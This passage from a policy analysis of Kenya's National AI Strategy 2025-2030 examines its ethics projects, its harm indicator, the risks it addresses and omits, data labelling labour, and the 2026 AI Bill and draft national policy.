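The ethics enabler is more specific than the governance one, mainly because much of it concerns the government's own use of AI. In *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, the Global Center on AI Governance reports that Kenya scored 4.68 for government action in a 2024 index of responsible AI, a score it calls particularly low.

The strongest commitment is an ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector, the only flagship project that the Ministry calls "mandatory". The government would still need a law, regulation or binding instruction to impose it. The Ministry doesn't specify what officials would assess, whether they would publish the results or whether a bad result could stop a project.

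Kenya already has a similar duty that settles some of these questions. Section 31 of the Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. It must describe the processing, its necessity, its risks and the planned safeguards, and the organisation must submit it 60 days before processing begins. Courts have enforced this duty against the state. According to Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation, Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout of the Huduma Card, a digital identity card, because the government had not done an assessment first.

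An ethical assessment could still help by covering systems that use no personal data, and harms such as job losses or poor service for people who speak minority languages. But if its procedures are weaker than section 31's, officials may treat it as a form to fill in after they have chosen a supplier.

It is also unclear whether the duty would apply to the police and security services. Security is one of the strategy's eight priority sectors, but none of the examples of planned uses, such as health chatbots, tutoring systems and farming advice, involve it. An exemption for security would free many of the systems most likely to be used for surveillance from the duty, and surveillance is one of the risks the Ministry raises.

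Guidelines for "accountable" procurement and deployment would apply to AI that the government buys. Interviewees asked for clear lines of responsibility for AI decisions and warned that officials may lack the skills to maintain the systems they procure. Contracts could address both problems, for instance by requiring suppliers to provide test results and fix faults. The Ministry would also need to reconcile these guidelines with its planned preference for Kenyan AI products, since a local product may be less safe than the alternatives.

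Outside government, the main project is to write sector-specific ethical standards that reflect national values and take account of vulnerable groups. The Ministry doesn't list the sectors or make their regulators responsible, and the project's wording allows both "standards" and "requirements", so it isn't clear whether private companies would have to comply.

The last project under this objective is a way for citizens to complain about AI and get redress. The Ministry suggests that a body such as the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman, could run it. The ombudsman handles complaints about public bodies, so it would better suit someone wrongly refused a benefit by a government system than a customer of a private lender or a user of a foreign chatbot. The commission had no seat on the strategy's working group.

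### The incident indicator

The Ministry will judge these four projects by a reduction in reported "incidents involving unsafe or harmful AI behaviours", such as data breaches and privacy violations. This is one of the few indicators in the strategy meant to measure harm rather than activity, but the number of reported incidents will probably rise if the projects work.

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them people report. Suppose AI systems in Kenya cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and people report only 2% of them, or 20, because they don't know where to complain. The government then opens the complaints route and runs its planned awareness campaign on AI rights, and people start reporting 10% of incidents. If the impact assessments also work and incidents fall to 800, the indicator will rise from 20 reports to 80 even though harm has fallen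 by a fifth.

The number of recorded incidents could also stay low because the complaints office was hard to find, or because public bodies that wanted to look safe avoided recording them. Growth in the use of AI would distort the figure further, since ten times as many systems could cause more incidents in total even if each were much safer.

The examples in brackets are also a problem because many data breaches involve no AI. Section 43 of the Data Protection Act already requires organisations to notify the Data Commissioner within 72 hours of learning that someone has obtained personal data without authority, if there is a real risk of harm. The Ministry could use those notifications as a baseline, but they would measure cybersecurity more than AI and wouldn't include a biased benefits system.

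The Ministry could fix the indicator fairly easily. It could expect reports to rise for the first two or three years, use that period to set a baseline, and then track serious incidents relative to the number of systems in use. The share of complaints resolved would be a useful measure from the start.

### The risks named and the risks left out

The Ministry discusses risks in several parts of the final strategy, including the introduction, a list of public concerns and a table of challenges. The table below pairs the main risks with the flagship projects that come closest to addressing them.

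| Risk | What the Ministry fears | Closest flagship projects |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Automation in manufacturing, agriculture and services | Review of employment law; general AI training |
| Bias | Discrimination and wider inequality | Impact assessments; data labelling policies; inclusion framework |
| Surveillance | Invasive use of AI against people | Impact assessments, though no project names surveillance |
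| Disinformation | Deepfakes that undermine trust in media and institutions | Partnerships with global technology companies; awareness campaign |
| Cyberattack | Automated phishing and sophisticated hacking | Threat detection; task force; cybersecurity policy |
| Foreign control of data | Exploitation, manipulation and threats to national security | Data residency rules; controls on access to data |
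| Energy use | Long-term effects on Kenya's natural resources | Review of power supply to raise the share of green energy |

The strategy responds most directly to cyberattack. Its plan for disinformation is weaker because it relies on global technology companies that the Ministry elsewhere associates with "data colonialism and extractive practices". Kenya may have no alternative, because those companies control the platforms on which false material spreads. The strategy's data centres would add to the energy problem. Kenya has gone further on this issue internationally than in the strategy. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that the country led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and the environment in December 2025.

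The list doesn't include the severe risks that researchers associate with the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Two of the most discussed are that people could lose control of such systems and that the systems could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The final strategy discusses neither, and its one warning about a "loss of control" concerns Kenyan data held abroad. The Ministry cites the Bletchley Declaration, which Kenya signed in 2023 and which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. But it summarises the declaration only as a call to identify AI risks and base policy on them.

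This emphasis can be defended as suited to Kenya's circumstances. The people consulted worried about jobs, privacy, misinformation and foreign companies, and a national strategy should respond to those concerns. No Kenyan company was close to building a frontier model, and the government had little influence over those that were. Money spent studying hypothetical weapons risks could not have gone to problems Kenyans already faced. Staff who learn to audit a credit-scoring system would also gain skills they could later use on more powerful models.

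The counterargument is that a dangerous model could harm Kenya even if it was built elsewhere. Kenyans use the same foreign models as everyone else, and an attack on a hospital or a payment system can come from anywhere. The Ministry accepts this reasoning for cyberattacks, and it seems to apply to other kinds of misuse too. Kenya had also joined a network whose main purpose is to evaluate advanced AI.

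The first argument justifies spending most of the money on everyday harms, but not leaving out severe ones entirely. The Ministry could have asked the proposed institute to follow foreign test results and advise the government when a new model raised a serious concern. That would need a few people and no supercomputer. The subject reached Kenyan policymakers later. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a September 2026 meeting at Daystar University on the findings of the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose models.

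### Data labelling work

Many Kenyans already work in the AI industry as data labellers, which the strategy presents as a strength in one place and a problem in another. In its table of strengths, the Ministry cites young workers who support "international companies such as Sama" through outsourced data processing and labelling. But its interviewees described many Kenyans as stuck in "bottom-of-pyramid and entry-level jobs such as data annotation". Both descriptions can be true, since the work provides income and experience but may lead nowhere. The Ministry doesn't reconcile them or discuss what the jobs are like.

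No flagship project addresses labellers' pay, hours, job security or support for those who have to view disturbing material. Four projects come near the subject:

- The planned "data labelling and classification policies" are meant to reduce bias in datasets. They concern the quality of the labels, not the treatment of the people who produce them.
- A mentoring, apprenticeship and career development programme could help some labellers move into better jobs, which is what the interviewees wanted. It wouldn't improve the jobs they left.
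- The review of employment law could lead to stronger protection for outsourced workers, and is probably the best opening. The Ministry gives its purpose only as reflecting "the demands of AI".
- A project to promote "inclusivity in the data value chain" might include labellers, but the Ministry doesn't define the phrase.

The indicators could encourage more of the same work. One indicator under the research pillar counts new hires who "support the AI development and deployment process". A labeller on a short contract would count as much as an engineer who designs models, so a large new outsourcing centre could greatly improve the figure.

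The strategy is also likely to increase demand for labelling, because the Ministry wants investment in annotating datasets that reflect Kenya's people and environments. Where the government pays for that work, it could set minimum terms through the procurement guidelines it already plans to write. This would be much easier than regulating foreign clients, and it wouldn't have to wait for the AI Act.

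## Responses to the strategy and what has been done since

Academics, lawyers and consultants mostly welcomed the strategy in 2025. Disagreement grew sharper in 2026, when a senator proposed an AI law well before the Ministry had planned to write one.

### Academic reviews

In July 2025 the University of Cape Town published a review of the strategy by Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri, who had no part in drafting it. She sorted parts of the strategy into hits and misses. She liked the vision of regional leadership, the eight guiding principles and the focus on health, education and agriculture. She also counted the consultation as a hit because it followed the constitution's principles on public participation. That seems generous given that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft, though the earlier town halls support her view.

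Her main objection is that the strategy treats local communities only as sources of data, checkers of systems and passive consumers. She argues that these communities create and look after knowledge that AI developers need. Health care AI, for example, can't work without local languages, so speakers of those languages must adapt it before they can use it.

Muchiri also objects that the strategy relies on intellectual property law and ignores the customary laws through which communities govern shared knowledge. Intellectual property law can give one party exclusive rights over material that many people created. She notes that such rights over a compilation of African languages have already restricted linguistic research.

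The Ministry's strategy promotes models based on local data and languages, and the *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* schedules new language datasets for 2026–27 and the training of Kenyan language models for 2028–30. This would help with the language problem but wouldn't settle who owns the data. The roadmap's plan for data property rights covers "personal, enterprise, and public data", but knowledge that a community holds in common doesn't fit any of these. Fixing this would be much easier before the government collects the language data than afterwards.

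CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* is almost entirely positive. It praises the strategy's aim of making Kenya a net exporter of AI, its attention to data sovereignty and its fit with the African Union's continental strategy. It also says the strategy "explicitly addresses" citizens' concerns about job losses, although the strategy's most relevant projects are only a legal review and general training.

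CIPIT's praise for the strategy is weak evidence because its director was the drafting team's legal expert. The analysis also singles out a stakeholder-mapping method that CIPIT's own researchers developed. Its most useful point is that Kenya will have to balance national control with international standards, which was also an issue for foreign companies.

### Companies and their advisers

Inside Privacy, a blog by the American law firm Covington, warned multinationals that Kenya might change its standards for consent and press them to keep data in the country. It pointed to commercial opportunities in new data centres and research hubs, but said procurement rules could restrict telecoms companies and large cloud providers. It also advised health companies to watch how regulators apply ethical guidelines to AI used in diagnosis.

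On data residency, the Ministry replied that data could still leave Kenya under controls and that it would work towards compatible laws across East Africa. The roadmap lists data sovereignty policies and construction of the first new AI data centre for 2026–27, and guidelines for implementing the policies for 2028–30. If the government keeps to this order, companies will have somewhere in Kenya to run AI systems before the detailed rules arrive. However, the roadmap does not provide for delaying the rules if the data centre is late.

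EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) was more upbeat. In October 2025, the accounting firm told investors that the strategy reduced regulatory uncertainty and advised them to talk to regulators early to help shape policy. The strategy did give companies a rough idea of the order in which new rules would come, but less than four months after EY's advice, a senator published a bill with criminal penalties.

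The Kenyan law firm Bowmans was at least as positive. John Syekei, a partner, told Bizcommunity that the reforms could unlock funding, create jobs and attract global AI firms. He may well be right, but Bowmans had a lawyer on the strategy's working group and would probably advise some of those firms. EY and Covington also sell advice on new regulation, though neither has the same link to the drafting.

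The government has also presented the strategy as good for smaller companies. Susan Mang'eni, the senior civil servant for small business, described it in July 2026 as a way to help entrepreneurs adopt AI and lower their costs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). She was speaking for the government at a conference organised by KEPSA, the business alliance.

### An AI bill before the policy was ready

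The Ministry had planned to write a national AI policy and try voluntary rules before proposing an Act. Techweez's *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026) reported the start of work on the policy in January 2026, nearly ten months after the strategy's launch. By then others wanted faster action. iAfrica reported that on 6 February the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Less than two weeks later, Senator Karen Nyamu published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026.

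The policy and the bill then moved forward separately. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) gives the bill's early dates, and Digital Policy Alert gives the date when the public dialogue on the policy began.

| Date in 2026 | National policy | AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | | Publication |
| 9 March | Ministry launches a National Dialogue on AI | |
| 2 April | | First reading in the Senate |
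| 21 July to 4 August | Public comment on the draft | |
| 16 October | | Press reports that the Senate's ICT committee has rejected it |
| 4 December | | Press reports that the committee wants the Senate to wait for the policy |

The bill would create much stronger oversight than anything in the strategy. An AI Commissioner would register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). A separate authority would set standards and run regulatory sandboxes, and an advisory committee would track new risks. Fines could reach Sh5 million (about $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and offences such as making harmful deepfakes could bring up to two years in prison.

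Some in government supported this. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, reported a speech in which Raymond Omollo, the senior civil servant for internal security, warned of cyberattacks on public institutions and online manipulation before the next general election. Ngugi took this to mean that the government had decided not to wait for a crisis before regulating AI. EY (2026) called the bill a significant step in the gradual move towards regulation that the strategy had described. That is hard to justify, because the voluntary rules that were meant to come first had barely begun.

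Most of the criticism was that the bill came too early and went too far. *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) contrasted the bill with the flexible, principles-based approach that other countries increasingly prefer. *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Nyongesa, 2026) raised the concern that a student who used AI to write code could get caught by rules meant for billion-dollar companies. Participants in the strategy's focus groups had raised the same fears about small developers.

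In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a University of Nairobi briefing on the same bill despite the year in its title, Latif (2026) made a different criticism, suggesting that the bill dealt with AI's effects on individuals but overlooked its effects on the country. The strategy contains more about these national effects, especially foreign control of data and dependence on imported technology. An Act based on the strategy would therefore probably look quite different from Nyamu's bill.

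The Senate's ICT committee agreed with those who thought the bill was too strict. It found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry, and feared that they would drive local developers out. Ngugi thought this concern was fair because many Kenyan start-ups adapt open-source tools on thin margins, but pointed out that rejecting the bill left Kenya without a dedicated AI law.

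By December the committee thought AI legislation should wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. This was a recommendation to the Senate, so it didn't end the bill by itself.

The committee's position is close to the Ministry's original plan, and it has some merit. A policy could settle which regulator should do what before Parliament creates three new bodies. In *Kenya must act now to secure its future in artificial intelligence*, published in The Standard, another senator, Karungo Thang'wa, had also called for a national policy to put the strategy into practice. But excessive fines alone would be a poor reason to drop the whole bill, because senators could reduce them and keep the Commissioner. The delay also leaves Kenya without the Commissioner, which would have been an independent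 office of the kind respondents to the strategy's survey wanted.

Thiga cites an earlier example of the same problem, the 2023 robotics and AI bill, which Kenya's technology community strongly opposed. He concludes that future legislation will need extensive consultation.

### The draft national policy

The draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy is the clearest sign that the Ministry has followed up on its governance plans. It covers AI in every sector of the economy. Khusoko reported that it also applies to technologies such as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing if they meet at least two of four tests. The tests include whether a technology is changing quickly and whether existing law has gaps. Using tests could keep the policy useful for longer than a fixed list of technologies would, but regulators may disagree about what counts as a gap.

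*State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data* (Ogada, 2026) described new safeguards for citizens' data alongside plans for wider use of AI in banking, health care, farming and public services. The headline was premature, because the document was a draft and a policy doesn't bind companies as a law does. Much of the policy's practical effect would depend on changes to other laws. Issaias and Khaoma of Bowmans note in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the draft includes a roadmap for reforming existing legislation.

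The consultation was better than the one on the January draft of the strategy because people had about two weeks to comment instead of less than one, and the National Dialogue had started more than four months earlier. The minister, William Kabogo, said public feedback would shape how Kenya governs AI and protects rights, according to allAfrica. The Ministry could make that promise easier to check by publishing the submissions and explaining its changes, which it did not do in the final strategy.

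The committee's advice in December to wait for a national policy suggests that the policy still wasn't final. The bill now depends on a policy with no public completion date, so it could be delayed indefinitely. The roadmap is also inconsistent on timing. In its main text, the Act comes "as AI capabilities mature", but an annex lists a regulation on AI applications and security, and separate measures on generative AI, for 2026–27.

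On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee to lead the AI strategy and coordinate policy across government, according to The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026). This may help with coordination, because many of the strategy's projects depend on other ministries and a Cabinet committee has a much better chance than the Ministry of getting them to act. However, the committee was set up 15 months into a plan that runs to 2030, and it will still need to decide who is responsible for each project.

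### The safety institute

The roadmap defines the proposed safety institute's job slightly more clearly than the strategy does. The institute is to "lead research, oversight, and capacity building" in AI safety and governance. "Oversight" suggests more than an advisory role, but the roadmap doesn't give the institute legal powers, a budget or an opening date. At the end of 2025, the government had not yet established the institute but still intended to.

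The bill would have complicated this plan because its Commissioner would also have assessed risks and audited AI systems. If Parliament returns to the idea of a Commissioner, it will need to separate the Commissioner's role from the institute's. One sensible arrangement would be for the institute to develop tests and the Commissioner to enforce the results.

### Data centres and networks

The roadmap schedules construction of the first of three promised AI data centres, in Baringo, and an upgrade of the existing government data centre at Konza for 2026–27. Construction of the third, in Nairobi, would follow in 2028–30. The Konza upgrade should be cheaper and faster than a new building. In December 2026 the government had about a year left to meet the schedule for the first two.

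This list doesn't mention the data centre planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which the final strategy cites. That project wouldn't count towards the three, whatever its progress.

The roadmap reports more progress on fibre, with one government programme having laid 2,193 km across 19 underserved counties, or 88% of its target. It also sets a target of 5G coverage for 80% of the population by 2030. Nation's commentator noted that Safaricom was expanding its 5G network across all 47 counties, but that reaching the target would require much more investment in transmission and reliable power.

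It is unclear how firm these plans are. Nation calls the roadmap a draft, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as "under deliberation".

The government may also be looking to partners other than those who paid for the drafting. At the launch, the EU's ambassador promised investment in secure infrastructure and support for research and governance, according to BMZ Digital. The roadmap recommends closer cooperation on education and skills with countries along China's Belt and Road, and Kabogo spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These steps don't mean Kenya has turned away from Europe, and working with several partners could reduce its dependence on any one.

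### The data policy

The national data policy that the Ministry had promised was still a draft in June 2026, according to *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* (Gichana, 2026). The roadmap lists a "National Data Governance Policy (2025)" among existing policies, but it probably did so before the government had adopted the policy.

The draft goes beyond the privacy rules in the Data Protection Act. Gichana explains that it also covers the use and economic value of data, particularly non-personal data. This matters for AI because crop records, maps and weather readings can be valuable for training models but are largely outside privacy law.

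### Training and public money

The largest training programme aims to give AI skills to 100,000 public servants. CIPIT presents it as one of the government's efforts since the strategy's launch, and says Kenya plans to share the model with 37 other African countries. However, the ICT Authority notice that CIPIT cites is dated 6 March 2025, three weeks before the launch, so the programme can't be attributed entirely to the strategy. The notice gave July 2025 as the start date, but the United Nations Development Programme was still reporting on the validation of the training blueprint in mid-August. CIPIT doesn't say how many people have been trained.

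Some of CIPIT's other examples have the same problem. It cites Konza's data centre and an agreement with a cyberschool to train young people as signs of continuing commitment, but its source for both is the strategy itself, so they must have existed, or at least been under way, before the launch. A planned AI centre of excellence at Konza, run by the African Centre for Technology Studies, would be a more useful sign of progress if it opens.

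CIPIT wrote that the government had "fully committed" to the strategy by allocating Sh152 billion. This is very probably wrong, since Njaaga found that the financing was still unresolved a year after the launch.

Tax policy may have made things harder for start-ups. In July 2026 Techweez reported that the Finance Act 2026 had raised the cost of software and cloud services by 25%. The strategy promises to help 500 AI start-ups with cloud costs by giving them free credits.

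On 12 October 2026, Techweez reported that Microsoft was shutting its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi. The closure makes the lack of any project designed to keep skilled workers in Kenya more pressing than it was at the strategy's launch.
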